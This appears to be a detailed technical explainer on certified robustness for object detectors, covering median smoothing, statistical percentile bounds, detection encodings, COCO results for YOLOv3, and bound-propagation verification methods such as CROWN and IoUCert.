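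4. By the choice of $\Lambda$, $E(x)$ is at least $\overline p$. Hence

$$\Phi^{-1}(E(x+\delta))\ge\Phi^{-1}(\overline p)-\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}=\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

5. So $E(x+\delta)\ge p$. On the attacked image, at least a share $p$ of the noisy outputs is still at or below $\Lambda$, and the $p$-th percentile can't exceed $\Lambda$.

In the example, the detector puts the edge at or below 207.2 for 92.5% of the noisy copies of the clean image. An attack can lower that share to 50% but no further, so the median stays at or below 207.2. The same argument in the other direction gives the lower limit.

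This is Cohen and colleagues' classifier certificate applied to the question "is the edge at or below pixel 207.2?" A vote of 92.5% to 7.5% gives a certified radius of 0.36.

### When the limits are tight, and when they jump

When the outputs are normally distributed, no method can certify a narrower range from the noisy outputs alone, because the edge position could be a linear function of the pixel values that moves 20 pixels per unit of $\ell_2$ distance. Noise of 0.25 would then give the outputs a standard deviation of 5, as in the example, and an attack of size 0.36 could move the median by exactly 7.2 pixels.

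The limits are much more fragile when the outputs fall into separate groups. Suppose the detector usually places the edge near 200 but, in 10% of the noisy copies, responds to a different object and places it at 350. The median barely changes, but the upper limit, which is the 92.5th percentile, rises to 350, and the certificate for the box is probably lost. So although the output of median smoothing is insensitive to outliers, its certificate at this radius tolerates them only up to 7.5% on each side.

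### Estimating the limits from 2,000 samples

As with a classifier's vote shares, we have to estimate these percentiles from samples. Chiang and colleagues run the detector on $n$ = 2,000 noisy copies and sort the outputs as $K_1\le K_2\le\dots\le K_n$. The 1,850th value is the natural estimate of the 92.5th percentile, but it would be below the true percentile about half the time. They therefore use a value far enough up the list to be 99.999% confident that it is above the true percentile.

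The confidence follows from counting. The value $K_q$ is at least as high as the true percentile unless $q$ or more of the samples fall below it, and each sample does so with probability at most $\overline p$. So

$$\mathbb{P}\big[K_q\ge\overline h_{\overline p}(x)\big]\ge\sum_{i=0}^{q-1}\binom{n}{i}\,\overline p^{\,i}\,(1-\overline p)^{n-i}.$$

This holds for any distribution of outputs. With $n$ = 2,000 and $\overline p$ = 0.925, the smallest $q$ that reaches 99.999% is 1,899, and by symmetry the lower limit is the 102nd value. (The formula printed in the paper sums from 1 to $q$, which is off by one. It would accept the 1,898th value, with a true confidence of 99.9989%.)

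In the example, the sampled limits are typically 200 ± 8.2, about a pixel wider on each side than the exact ones. Ten times as many samples would narrow them to about ± 7.5. The extra margin also lowers the tolerance for outliers. If 5% of the copies put the edge at 350, the exact 92.5th percentile rises only from 207.2 to 209.7, but the sampled upper limit, which is the 1,899th of 2,000 sorted values, is one of the outliers in somewhat under half of all runs.

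The number of samples limits the radius too. If we can't be 99.999% sure that the largest of 2,000 values exceeds the percentile, there is no finite upper limit. This happens once $\epsilon$ exceeds about 2.5$\sigma$, or 0.63 at this noise level. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the general trade-off for classifiers, where fewer samples mean either more false claims of robustness or more failures to certify robust inputs.

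The lemma applies to the exact median, but the detector returns the 1,000th of its 2,000 sorted values, which varies from run to run. In the example, its standard deviation is only 0.14 pixels. To cover this variation rigorously, one could certify the 45th and 55th percentiles instead of the median, which would widen the bounds by about 0.6 pixels on each side.

### Many coordinates at once

The 99.999% confidence applies to one limit on one number. The remaining 1 in 100,000 chance that the limit is invalid comes from the noise drawn during certification, not from the attack. A valid limit holds for every perturbation within the radius.

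A box has four edges, and Chiang and colleagues also treat its label as a number. Each of these five numbers needs a lower and an upper limit, so certifying a box takes ten limits. The union bound, which adds up the separate chances of failure whether or not they are independent, gives at least 99.99% confidence that all ten are valid. For an image with 20 boxes, the confidence is at least 99.8%. Across 5,000 such images there are a million limits, and we should expect up to ten to be wrong. An invalid limit means that the proof has failed there, but not necessarily that a successful attack exists.

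Ten errors in a million limits hardly affect a reported average, but someone may need every limit to hold at once. For 99% confidence in all million limits, each one may fail with probability at most 1 in 100 million. With 2,000 samples, that means using the 88th and 1,913th values instead of the 102nd and 1,899th, which widens the range in the example only from ± 8.2 to ± 8.5 pixels.

### Certifying the whole box with one distance

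Taking a separate median for each edge can produce a box that the detector never predicted. Suppose the noisy copies divide equally among three boxes, with left and right edges at 0 and 10, 4 and 30, and 8 and 12. The median left edge is 4 and the median right edge is 12, and the box with those edges is not one of the three.

*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) avoids this by treating the whole output as one point in a space with a distance. For boxes, it uses the Jaccard distance, 1 − IoU. The smoothed output is the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs.

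To certify it, they find a radius $R$ such that the ball of that radius around the clean output contains more than half of the noisy outputs after any allowed attack. By the same reasoning as in the percentile lemma, the ball must contain 92.5% of them before the attack when $\epsilon/\sigma$ = 1.44. The smallest ball that contains at least half of the attacked outputs has a radius of at most $R$. The two balls must share an output, so by the triangle inequality their centres are at most $2R$ apart.

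Finding the smallest ball is NP-complete for a general distance, so Kumar and Goldstein instead return the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others, which raises the guarantee to $3R$. They also add a margin for the error in estimating the output, which the median procedure doesn't account for. Their method abstains when the samples don't meet this margin.

A test of median smoothing used a face detector on fifty images. For perturbation radii from 0.1 to 0.5, with noise set to half the radius, the median certified distance stayed below 0.2. So on a typical image, the box detected under attack overlaps the clean one with an IoU of at least 0.8.

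The factor of 2 or 3 makes center smoothing's guarantee much weaker for boxes. For example, a box 100 pixels wide might shift sideways as a whole under noise, with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. Median smoothing certifies each vertical edge to within 7.2 pixels, and the worst box within those limits has an IoU of 0.86 with the clean one. Center smoothing guarantees an IoU of only 0.67 with the factor of 2 and 0.51 with the factor of 3, even though it should have an advantage when the edges move together. These figures leave out sampling error.

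The guarantee also compares the attacked box with the clean box, not with the ground truth. The Jaccard distance (1 − IoU) obeys the triangle inequality, so we can bound the attacked box's distance from the truth by adding the clean box's distance from the truth to the certified distance. If the clean box has an IoU of 0.82 with the truth and the certified distance is 0.2, the attacked box has an IoU of at least 1 − 0.18 − 0.2 = 0.62 with the truth.

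### Trimmed averages

Other researchers kept the average and tried to repair it. Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024), in *RS-Reg*, let the user choose an accepted range for the output. If a noisy output falls in that range with probability $p_A$, it still does so with probability at least $P$ under any perturbation up to

$$\epsilon=\sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(P)\big).$$

For the left edge and an accepted range of 190 to 210, $p_A$ is 0.954. Requiring $P$ = 0.5, which is enough to keep the median in the range, gives a radius of 0.42. The percentile lemma certifies the same range up to a radius of 0.50, because it treats outputs that are too high separately from those that are too low.

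Their guarantee for the average requires bounded outputs, since a single extreme value can move an average anywhere. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models* (Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues, 2024) removes this restriction by discarding a share $\alpha$ of the sorted outputs at each end before averaging. With $\alpha$ = 0 this is the ordinary average, and as $\alpha$ approaches one half it becomes the median. The trimmed average must lie inside the accepted range if the number of outputs outside that range is no greater than the number discarded from each end. In the paper's example, each of 50 samples is inside the range with probability 0.9. The trimmed average is then inside with probability at least 0.94 for $\alpha$ = 0.15 and at least 0.99 for $\alpha$ = 0.2. Without trimming, the guaranteed probability is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.005.

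This guarantee applies to the value the program computes from its samples, so it has no gap between exact and sampled medians. But it covers each coordinate separately, so at $P$ = 0.9 the union bound guarantees only a 60% chance that all four edges are in range. A much higher $P$ is possible with heavy trimming and many samples. For the left edge, with 2,000 samples, $\alpha$ = 0.49 and $P$ = 99.999%, the radius is still about 0.39 if $p_A$ is known exactly.

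### Averages with variance and gradient

The weakness of the original mean certificate lies in how little it uses about the outputs. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, add the variance $C$ of the noisy outputs, which gives

$$|g(x+\delta)-g(x)|\le\sqrt{C\,\big(e^{\epsilon^2/\sigma^2}-1\big)}.$$

In the example this is ± 13.2 pixels. That is a huge improvement on 28 to 382, but it is still nearly twice the ± 7.2 of the median. They then add the length $\|\mathbf{G}\|$ of the gradient of $g$, which measures how fast the smoothed output changes at $x$:

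$$|g(x+\delta)-g(x)|\le\sqrt{C-\sigma^2\|\mathbf{G}\|^2}\,\sqrt{e^{\epsilon^2/\sigma^2}-1-\epsilon^2/\sigma^2}+\epsilon\,\|\mathbf{G}\|.$$

If $f$ is linear, the gradient accounts for all of the variance, the first term is zero, and the limit is ± 7.2, the same as for the median. If the gradient is zero, the limit is ± 11.0.

On 100 rotated handwritten digits, where the network predicts the angle with a tolerance of 10 degrees, the method's strongest version had a mean certified radius of 0.210, against 0.120 for α-smoothing. On estimating age from faces, with a tolerance of six years, the radii were 2.152 and 0.817. The α-smoothing certificate is different from the percentile lemma, so these gains don't show that the method would beat the lemma. The statistical guarantee is also weaker than the binomial one, because the confidence intervals for the variance and gradient are only approximately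 valid for a finite sample. In a check of 100 digits, an attack succeeded inside the certified radius on two.

Median smoothing has spread to other tasks. *Stochastic BIQA* (2024) applies it to image-quality scores, and *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (2024) draws on it for watermarks. Averaging is still used, for example in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026).

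The median also handles missed detections better than the average does, an advantage these comparisons don't measure. A detector will miss the object in some noisy copies, and those copies have no left edge. Chiang and colleagues record the missing value as infinity, which makes the average and variance infinite but shifts the percentiles only slightly. If the detector misses the pedestrian in 3% of the copies, the exact limits on the median move from 192.8 and 207.2 to 192.9 and 208.4. Recording the missing edges as 416 instead would keep the variance finite, but the variance-based limit on the average would grow from ± 13 to ± 98 pixels.

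## How is a whole detector certified by smoothing, and how well does it work?

The percentile lemma certifies one number at a time, such as the left edge of one box, and assumes that we can find the same edge in the output for every noisy copy of the image. But a detector's list of detections changes in length and order from copy to copy. Chiang and colleagues therefore treat everything from the noisy image to the final list as a single function, and add a step that rewrites the list as a vector of fixed length. They then apply median smoothing to each entry separately.

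### From a list to fixed slots

For each noisy copy of the image, the wrapped function goes through five steps.

1. A denoiser removes most of the noise.
2. The base detector processes the cleaned copy and returns its final list of boxes, after the score threshold and NMS.
3. The encoder sorts the boxes into bins by label, by location or by both. For location, it divides the image into a 3 × 3 grid and uses the cell that contains the box's centre.
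4. Within each bin, it orders the boxes by objectness or by location and writes them into numbered slots. Each slot holds five numbers, which are the four edges and the label.
5. It fills every unused slot with infinity.

The smoothed detector takes the median of each number over 2,000 copies and converts the result back into boxes. Because the lemma holds for any function, none of these steps, including NMS, needs its own proof. In the street image, noise may lead NMS to keep candidate B instead of candidate A. The pedestrian's slot then holds a slightly different box, which only widens the spread of the box's edge coordinates across the copies.

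### How one extra box can spoil every slot

Suppose the street image is 416 by 416 pixels and contains a second car, whose box runs from pixel 340 to pixel 410. The base detector normally reports the pedestrian and both cars. In 200 of the 2,000 noisy copies, the lamp post's score rises above the threshold, so the detector also reports it as a pedestrian. Without bins, and with the boxes ordered from left to right, the left edges are as follows, ignoring small movements under noise.

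| Slot | Left edge in 1,800 copies | Left edge in 200 copies | Certified range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 (pedestrian) | 20 (lamp post) | 20 to 100 |
| 2 | 200 (first car) | 100 (pedestrian) | 100 to 200 |
| 3 | 340 (second car) | 200 (first car) | 200 to 340 |
| 4 | empty | 340 (second car) | 340 to infinity |

The detector found all three real objects in every copy, but none of them is certified. In slot 1, the right edge can be as low as 40, where the lamp post ends, while the left edge can be as high as 100. These bounds allow a box with no area, so the worst-case IoU is 0. The same happens in slots 2 and 3.

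With binning by label, only the pedestrian loses its certificate, since the cars now have their own bin and always fill the same two slots. Location bins don't help the pedestrian here, because its centre and the lamp post's lie in the same grid cell. Ordering the boxes by objectness does help. The lamp post scores lower than the pedestrian, so it goes into the second slot of the pedestrian bin and the pedestrian stays in the first. But under this ordering, two cars that score 0.75 and 0.72 can easily swap places under noise.

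Bins can also make the smoothed detector miss objects. If an object's centre lies where four grid cells meet, it may fall in each cell in about a quarter of the copies. Its slot in every cell is then empty in most copies, so the smoothed detector misses the object even though the base detector found it in every copy.

Chiang and colleagues also treat the label as a number and certify it only when its lower and upper limits agree. Without label bins, the median depends on how the classes are numbered. If 40% of the copies give class 1, 20% give class 2 and 40% give class 3, the median is class 2, the least common answer. With label bins, every box in a bin has the same label, so a box whose label changes disappears from one bin and appears in another.

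### Empty slots and vanished objects

Filling the unused slots with infinity makes a missing object count in the percentiles. For 2,000 copies and a radius of 0.36, the certified limits are the 102nd and 1,899th sorted values. If a slot is empty in 102 copies or more, or about 5% of them, the 1,899th value is infinite and the box has no certificate. The number of copies that fill a slot therefore determines what an attacker might do to it:

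| Copies that fill the slot | Smoothed output | Possible effect of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,899 to 2,000 | a box | can move the box within finite limits |
| 1,000 to 1,898 | a box | may make it vanish |
| 102 to 999 | nothing | may make a box appear |
| 0 to 101 | nothing | none: the slot stays empty |

The last row lets Chiang and colleagues bound how many boxes the smoothed detector can output under any attack within the radius, including boxes for invented objects that were absent from its output on the clean image. With 80 classes and nine cells, there are 720 bins. If each bin has a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, this bound is wrong for at most 0.72% of images.

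### Certified recall and certified precision

A detection is certifiably correct if its label can't change and its worst-case IoU with the ground-truth box exceeds a threshold, here 0.5. Chiang and colleagues then define

$$\text{certified recall}=\frac{\text{certifiably correct detections}}{\text{ground-truth boxes}},\qquad \text{certified precision}=\frac{\text{certifiably correct detections}}{\text{largest possible number of detections}}.$$

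Both are lower limits on what the smoothed detector achieves under attack. The second denominator must include every slot that an attack could fill, so it covers the first three rows of the table above. The paper calls these slots "certifiably non-empty", but that phrase describes only the first row, and counting only that row would give too low a number. The published results fit the correct definition, because they imply a maximum count well above the number of boxes the detector outputs on clean images, and the slots that are sure to stay filled could never outnumber those boxes.

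In the street example, four slots can be filled in every case, and the encodings compare as follows:

| Encoding | Certified objects | Certified recall | Certified precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bins, left to right | none | 0/3 | 0/4 |
| Label bins, left to right | both cars | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| Label bins, by objectness | all three | 3/3 | 3/4 |

Even the last encoding doesn't reach a precision of 1, because an attack might turn the lamp post into a reported pedestrian.

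The objectness threshold is inside the wrapped function, so changing it produces a different smoothed detector. Chiang and colleagues evaluate five thresholds and take the area under the resulting step curve as a lower bound on AP.

### Results on COCO

The main experiment uses YOLOv3, trained in the ordinary way on MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with 80 object classes. Chiang and colleagues test it on 5,000 images with noise of $\sigma$ = 0.25 and a radius of $\epsilon$ = 0.36. The base detector has an AP of 48.66% at an IoU threshold of 0.5. After smoothing, the best encoding has an AP of 32.04% on clean images and a certified AP of 4.18%. (A second run of the comparison gives 31.93% and 4.21%.)

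| Objectness threshold | Precision | Recall | Certified precision | Certified recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 91.9% | 20.9% | 29.7% | 11.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 25.3% | 25.9% | 13.3% |
| 0.4 | 81.7% | 29.2% | 21.3% | 14.4% |
| 0.2 | 71.9% | 34.2% | 15.1% | 15.0% |
| 0.1 | 60.3% | 37.9% | 10.1% | 14.7% |

About one object in seven has a certificate at the looser thresholds, even though the certified AP is only 4.2%. The AP is lower because it multiplies recall by precision, and both are small. The strictest threshold alone contributes 0.114 × 0.297, or 3.4 of the 4.2 points. As the threshold loosens, recall barely grows and precision keeps falling.

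Part of the fall from 48.66% to 32% may come from how the results were measured. Five steps underestimate the area under a full curve and leave out everything below a threshold of 0.1. The paper doesn't specify whether the baseline uses the same five thresholds. The baseline's 48.66% is also below the 51.5% to 57.9% that Ultralytics lists as the original YOLOv3 results at three input sizes, so the evaluation settings probably differed from the usual ones.

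### The effect of sorting, binning and denoising

Chiang and colleagues tested each combination of bins and sorting rule, always with the denoiser:

| Bins | Sorted by | AP | Certified AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | objectness | 17.60% | 1.24% |
| None | location | 21.51% | 1.24% |
| Label | objectness | 25.27% | 2.67% |
| Label | location | 29.75% | 3.32% |
| Location | objectness | 27.48% | 3.23% |
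| Location | location | 28.90% | 2.67% |
| Both | objectness | 30.32% | 3.97% |
| Both | location | 32.04% | 4.18% |

Using both kinds of bin more than triples certified AP under either sorting rule. Sorting by location always improves AP on clean images, but its effect on certified AP is mixed.

The results at individual thresholds suggest why. Without bins, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.1 reduces certified recall from 6.8% to 3.8% when the encoder sorts by location, but raises it from 6.0% to 7.0% when it sorts by objectness. As in the lamp-post problem, a lower threshold admits many weak boxes that appear in only some copies. Location sorting can put them ahead of stable boxes, while objectness sorting tends to put them last. The highest certified recall in any of these experiments, 16.0%, comes from objectness sorting at the lowest threshold with both kinds of bin. Someone who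 mainly wants to avoid losing objects might therefore not choose the encoding with the best certified AP.

The denoiser matters even more. Without it, the best encoding's AP falls from 32.04% to 9.49%, and its certified AP falls from 4.18% to 0.44%. The noise added to each value has a standard deviation of about 64 grey levels on an 8-bit scale, and YOLOv3 had not been trained on such noisy images. The denoiser makes the method usable with an existing detector, and it doesn't weaken the proof because it is part of the wrapped function.

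A better base detector doesn't necessarily give a better certified one. Before smoothing, Mask R-CNN has an AP of 51.28% and Faster R-CNN 50.47%, both above YOLOv3. After smoothing, their APs fall to 30.53% and 29.89%, and their certified APs are only 1.67% and 1.54%. Chiang and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it. The two-stage detectors may produce more boxes that appear and disappear under noise, which would increase the largest possible number of detections and lower certified precision.

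### How small is a perturbation of 0.36?

The paper doesn't state the input size, which we need to convert the radius into grey levels. If YOLOv3 runs at 416 × 416, one of its usual sizes, and the noise goes onto pixel values between 0 and 1 at that resolution, the image has 519,168 values. A perturbation of length 0.36, spread evenly, changes each of them by

$$\frac{0.36\times255}{\sqrt{519{,}168}}\approx 0.13$$

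grey levels. At 320 × 320 the figure is 0.17, and at 608 × 608 it is 0.09. An 8-bit image can't even store a change that small. An attacker limited to whole grey levels could change about 8,400 values by one level each, or 1.6% of the image at 416 × 416.

Chiang and colleagues also varied the radius, using the first 500 images, an objectness threshold of 0.8 and the best encoding. On clean images, precision was 89.3% and recall was 16.1%. The second column below again assumes a 416 × 416 input, and the last column is calculated from the reported precision and recall.

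| Radius | Even change, in grey levels | Certified precision | Certified recall | Largest possible number of boxes, relative to the clean output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.04 | 63.1% | 13.5% | 1.2 times |
| 0.25 | 0.09 | 41.4% | 10.8% | 1.4 times |
| 0.36 | 0.13 | 28.9% | 9.1% | 1.8 times |
| 0.50 | 0.18 | 15.8% | 6.8% | 2.4 times |

Precision falls faster than recall because a larger radius both removes certificates and allows more extra boxes. At a radius of 0.50, 42% of the correct detections still have certificates, but the detector might output more than twice as many boxes as before.

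These percentages come from only the first 500 test images. A reviewer of the paper by Chiang and colleagues objected that these might not be a random sample, and that the differences between sorting methods were smaller than the sampling error. Results on the full test set support the first objection, since recall on clean images with the same encoding and threshold is 20.9% on the full set and 16.1% on the first 500. The meta-review assumed that the final version would include full test set results, AP figures and a discussion of speed, and it does. Only the comparison of radii still uses 500 images.

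### A loose bound or a weak attack?

At an objectness threshold of 0.8, the certificates allow recall to fall from 20.9% to 11.4%. When Chiang and colleagues attacked the smoothed detector with Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), an early attack on the classification stage of detectors, recall fell by only 1.1%. They conclude that the bound is probably quite loose.

The bound is probably loose. The percentile lemma assumes the worst possible function, and the box certificate assumes that all four edges reach their worst positions together. Certified recall also treats each object as if the attacker could use the whole perturbation on it. If ten objects depended on ten separate regions of the image, an attacker who targeted them all equally would have only 0.36/√10, or 0.11, for each. Certified recall at a radius of 0.10 is about one and a half times what it is at 0.36, so this assumption alone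 could lower certified recall substantially. In a real detector the regions overlap, so the effect would be smaller.

Work on classifiers supports the same conclusion. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) addresses the gap between certified and observed robustness, and obtains tighter certificates by accounting for how quickly the network's output can change near the image.

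But the attack was also weak. It took 20 gradient steps with five noisy copies each, or about 100 copies per image, while running the smoothed detector once takes 2,000. With noise this strong, five copies give a poor estimate of the direction in which to change the image. DAG also targets labels, and the reported result concerns recall, so it shows little about invented boxes, which have a large effect on certified precision. One reviewer had asked for a powerful attack, ideally one designed for this defence, and adding noise samples to DAG only partly meets that request.

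The experiment also lacks a control, because Chiang and colleagues don't report what DAG does to the unsmoothed YOLOv3 at the same radius. As a rough comparison, Lébé and colleagues found that DAG, with up to 100 steps and an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.0, reduced the mAP of an undefended SSD from 79.8% to 20.9% on KITTI, a set of driving images. Their images are 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, so the average change is about 0.14 grey levels per value, close to the 0.13 in the COCO test. Perturbations of this size can evidently greatly weaken an ordinary detector, which makes it more likely that smoothing gives real protection, although the detector, the images and the number of steps all differ.

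So the bound is probably loose, but we can't work out from the 1.1% how loose it is. The worst recall that an attacker can cause lies between the certified value and the value after DAG, and only a much stronger attack would lower the top of that range. Even a tight certificate would help only at this very small radius. Another reviewer judged the certification rates too low for practical use, and Chiang and colleagues agree that the rates are far below what real applications require.

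### Which detector has the guarantee?

The certificate applies to the smoothed detector, which includes the noise, the denoiser, the encoding and the medians. It gives no guarantee for the original YOLOv3, even if an engineer certifies the smoothed version and then installs the plain one to save time. A missing certificate also doesn't show that the plain detector is fragile, since it might withstand every small attack and still fail on images with heavy noise.

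Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, emphasise this difference and verify the original network instead, including NMS. They report tighter IoU limits from fewer samples, but their guarantee is probabilistic in a different way. It covers all but a small share of the perturbations drawn at random from the set, and an attacker might find one of the rest. A valid limit from median smoothing has no such exceptions. Choosing between the two methods therefore means accepting either a modified, less accurate detector or a guarantee with exceptions.

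### The cost of 2,000 runs

Each smoothed detection requires 2,000 runs of the denoiser and the base detector. In *YOLOv3*, Redmon and Farhadi report 22 milliseconds per image for a fast setting and 51 milliseconds for a more accurate one. At those speeds, 2,000 runs take 44 or 102 seconds, excluding the denoiser. Processing the 5,000 COCO images at a single objectness threshold would take between two and a half and six days. Newer hardware is faster and can process many copies in parallel, but the total work is still 2,000 times that of the base detector. Lébé and colleagues find the method attractive because it deals directly with boxes and classes, but consider it hard to deploy where delays are critical.

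Using fewer copies makes certificates harder to get. With 500 copies at the same confidence and radius, the detector can miss an object in at most 14 of them, or 2.8%, instead of 5%. With 148, the smallest number that can give a finite upper limit, the detector must find the object in every copy. Using more copies would raise the allowed share of misses, but not above 7.5%, the most allowed with the exact percentile.

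A deployed system could use fewer copies than laboratory certification does. With 100 copies, the median edge in the earlier example would vary from run to run by about 0.6 pixels instead of 0.14. The certificate would need a larger allowance for this error, and an object detected in about half of the copies might appear in the output of some runs but not others.

Recent work on other tasks suggests two ways to speed up smoothing. *FS-IQA* (2025), a method for scoring image quality, applies median smoothing to noisy copies of a network's internal features, so only the final scoring stage has to run many times. A detector could in principle do the same after a single pass through its early layers, but the basic guarantee would then cover changes to the features. A guarantee for the image would also require a bound on how much a change to the image can alter those features. *Laplace-Bridged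 Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with an analytic approximation and certifies image classifiers nearly ten times faster. If detectors got the same speedup, the YOLOv3 example would still take roughly 4 to 10 seconds per image.

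## Can the original network be verified without smoothing?

A smoothed detector runs its network about 2,000 times per image, and its certificate doesn't cover the original network. Bound propagation analyses the original network directly, so the deployed detector is unchanged and runs at full speed. But the verifier has to bound the values that every layer can produce, and these bounds often become too wide to prove anything.

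### Three ways to bound the edge of a box

Suppose a tiny network predicts the left edge of a box from a brightness change $b$, which can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. It has two neurons and computes

$$z_0=100+10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(b+0.5)-10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(b),$$

where ReLU returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The edge is at 100 for low values of $b$, moves to 105 as $b$ rises from −0.5 to 0, and then stays there. A verifier has to prove that the edge never passes 106.

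Interval propagation handles each neuron separately. The first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1.5 and the second's between 0 and 1, so the edge lies between 100 + 0 − 10 = 90 and 100 + 15 − 0 = 115. The upper limit requires $b$ to be 1 in the first neuron and at most 0 in the second, which can't happen.

CROWN tracks how both neurons depend on $b$. It bounds each ReLU between two straight lines. The first neuron lies between $b+0.5$ and $0.75b+0.75$, and the second between $b$ and $0.5b+0.5$. CROWN then works backwards from the output. For the upper limit, it replaces the first neuron with its upper line and the second, which has a negative weight, with its lower line. This gives $107.5-2.5b$, which is at most 110. Swapping the lines gives a lower limit of 95. In a deeper network, CROWN repeats the substitution layer by layer until only pixel values remain.

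The lower line can have any slope from 0 to 1. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts these slopes to tighten the final limits. With a slope of 0.75 for the second neuron, the terms in $b$ cancel and the upper limit falls to 107.5, which is still too high.

Branch and bound finishes the proof by splitting the problem at $b$ = 0, where the second neuron switches on. For $b$ above 0, neither neuron needs an approximation and the edge is exactly 105. For $b$ below 0, the second neuron outputs 0 and the first is at most $0.5b+0.5$, so the edge is at most 105. One split is enough here, but in a large network each neuron that could be either on or off can double the number of cases.

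In interval propagation, the ranges widen with depth because the width of a neuron's range is the sum of its inputs' widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. The effects of positive and negative weights often cancel on a real image, but both widen the range. If the absolute weights into each neuron sum to 2, the ranges can grow about a thousandfold in ten layers.

CROWN preserves much of this cancellation. However, if a ReLU's input can lie between a negative limit $l$ and a positive limit $u$, the region between the ReLU and its upper line has area $\tfrac12|l|u$. Wide ranges in one layer therefore add more slack in the next and leave more neurons that may be either on or off.

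### Small networks on digits and runways

Cohen and colleagues, who work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, tested these methods on two small networks that output only the four edges of a box. One has two convolutional layers and locates a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection on a black background of 90 × 90 pixels. The other has three convolutional layers and locates the runway in 256 × 256 colour images from LARD, a dataset for runway detection during approach and landing. Its 40 test images are synthetic views of Reykjavík's domestic airport in clear weather, from 0.33 to 1.08 nautical miles away. (The work later appeared as *VerifIoU*, but the results here come from the version of March 2024.)

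A box counts as certified if its worst-case IoU is at least 0.5. The LARD results below use edge limits from CROWN, and the grey levels assume pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Perturbation | Size | In grey levels | Certified with plain IoU bound | Certified with exact IoU bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.0004 | 0.10 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| Noise | 0.0006 | 0.15 | 2.8% | 75.0% |
| Noise | 0.0008 | 0.20 | 0% | 27.8% |
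| Brightness | 0.004 | 1.0 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Brightness | 0.006 | 1.5 | 38.9% | 86.1% |
| Brightness | 0.008 | 2.0 | 11.1% | 66.7% |
| Contrast | 0.01 | up to 2.6 | 69.1% | 82.5% |
| Contrast | 0.02 | up to 5.1 | 32.0% | 58.8% |
| Contrast | 0.03 | up to 7.7 | 13.4% | 38.1% |

The noise and brightness percentages are consistent with a total of 36 images, perhaps because the network gets the other four wrong even without a perturbation. The contrast percentages can't come from 40 images or fewer, so they aren't directly comparable with the rest.

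The noise budgets are extremely small. Two different 8-bit images of the same size differ by at least one grey level in at least one pixel, so a budget of a fifth of a level includes no other 8-bit image. It can still cover some changes to a larger image that is then resized, because resizing averages neighbouring pixels and produces fractional values. On MNIST, the share of certified boxes falls from 100% at 0.05 grey levels to 66.6% at 0.10 and 7.7% at 0.15.

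For comparison, median smoothing at a radius of 0.36 covers every change of up to about 0.13 grey levels per value in a 416 × 416 image, along with many uneven changes that the noise budget excludes. It works on a full YOLOv3, but certifies only about one object in seven.

The LARD network withstands much larger changes in brightness than in noise. A brightness change shifts every pixel value by the same unknown amount, while noise can change each of the 196,608 values independently, in whichever direction moves the edge most. Some of the difference is therefore due to a real weakness of the network rather than loose bounds.

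The propagation method matters even more than the IoU bound. Plain interval propagation certified no boxes. CROWN-IBP, a hybrid that needs less computation than full CROWN, uses intervals for the inner layers and back-substitutes only from the output. At the smallest noise budget in the table, it certified 8.3% of LARD boxes, while full CROWN certified 97.2%. At the smallest brightness budget, it certified none, while full CROWN certified 94.4%. The LARD network has only six layers of weights, so the loss in a full detector would probably be far greater.

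Distant runways are the hardest to certify. On one image from an approach, a brightness change of half a grey level reduced the lower limit on IoU to 0.34. Cohen and colleagues attribute such failures to an unstable model when the aircraft is too far away, but there may be no brightness setting that produces an IoU that low. The same uncertainty in pixels also lowers the IoU more for a small box than for a large one. The ground-truth boxes range from 70 to 706 pixels, presumably in area. For a perfectly predicted square box, the certificate tolerates an uncertainty of about 1.2 pixels per edge at the smaller size and 3.9 at the larger.

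In a landing system, a second network may then find the runway's corners in a crop around the detected box. Cohen and colleagues compare their noise results for the detector with a 2023 analysis of such a network by Kouvaros and colleagues. The detector keeps all its certificates up to 0.0002, but the second network keeps all of its certificates only up to 0.00000001. Cohen and colleagues therefore take the smaller number as the limit for the whole system, a combination they call naive. It also doesn't account for the fact that a perturbation that moves the box changes the crop the second network receives.

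### Putting IoU inside the network

Cohen and colleagues compute edge limits first and the IoU afterwards. In *Formal Verification of Object Detection* (2024), Raviv, Elboher and colleagues instead encode IoU as part of the network, so the verifier can treat a threshold on IoU like any other condition on an output. In principle this could preserve the dependence between edges, because the linear expressions would continue through the IoU calculation. But according to Brückner and colleagues, the method produces loose bounds on the minimum, maximum and division operations. It too was demonstrated only on simple networks that output the corners of one box.

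### Verifying SSD and YOLO

IoUCert applies bound propagation to networks with anchors, many candidate boxes and confidence scores. Brückner and colleagues add their IoU calculation as an extra layer inside Venus, a verifier that combines back-substitution with branch and bound.

They tested four networks:

- an SSD with 11.3 million parameters, trained on LARD at 128 × 128 pixels;
- a simplified YOLOv2 with a small backbone, which takes 52 × 52 images of everyday objects from Pascal VOC;
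- two versions of YOLOv3-tiny, each with 8.7 million parameters, trained on LARD at 64 × 64 and 128 × 128 pixels.

YOLOv3 uses LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small number instead of setting them to zero. Earlier verifiers always used that number as the slope of the lower line. Brückner and colleagues use a slope of 1 when the input range extends further above zero than below it. For a multiplier of 0.1 and inputs between −2 and 5, this reduces the area between the two lines from 15.75 to 6.3.

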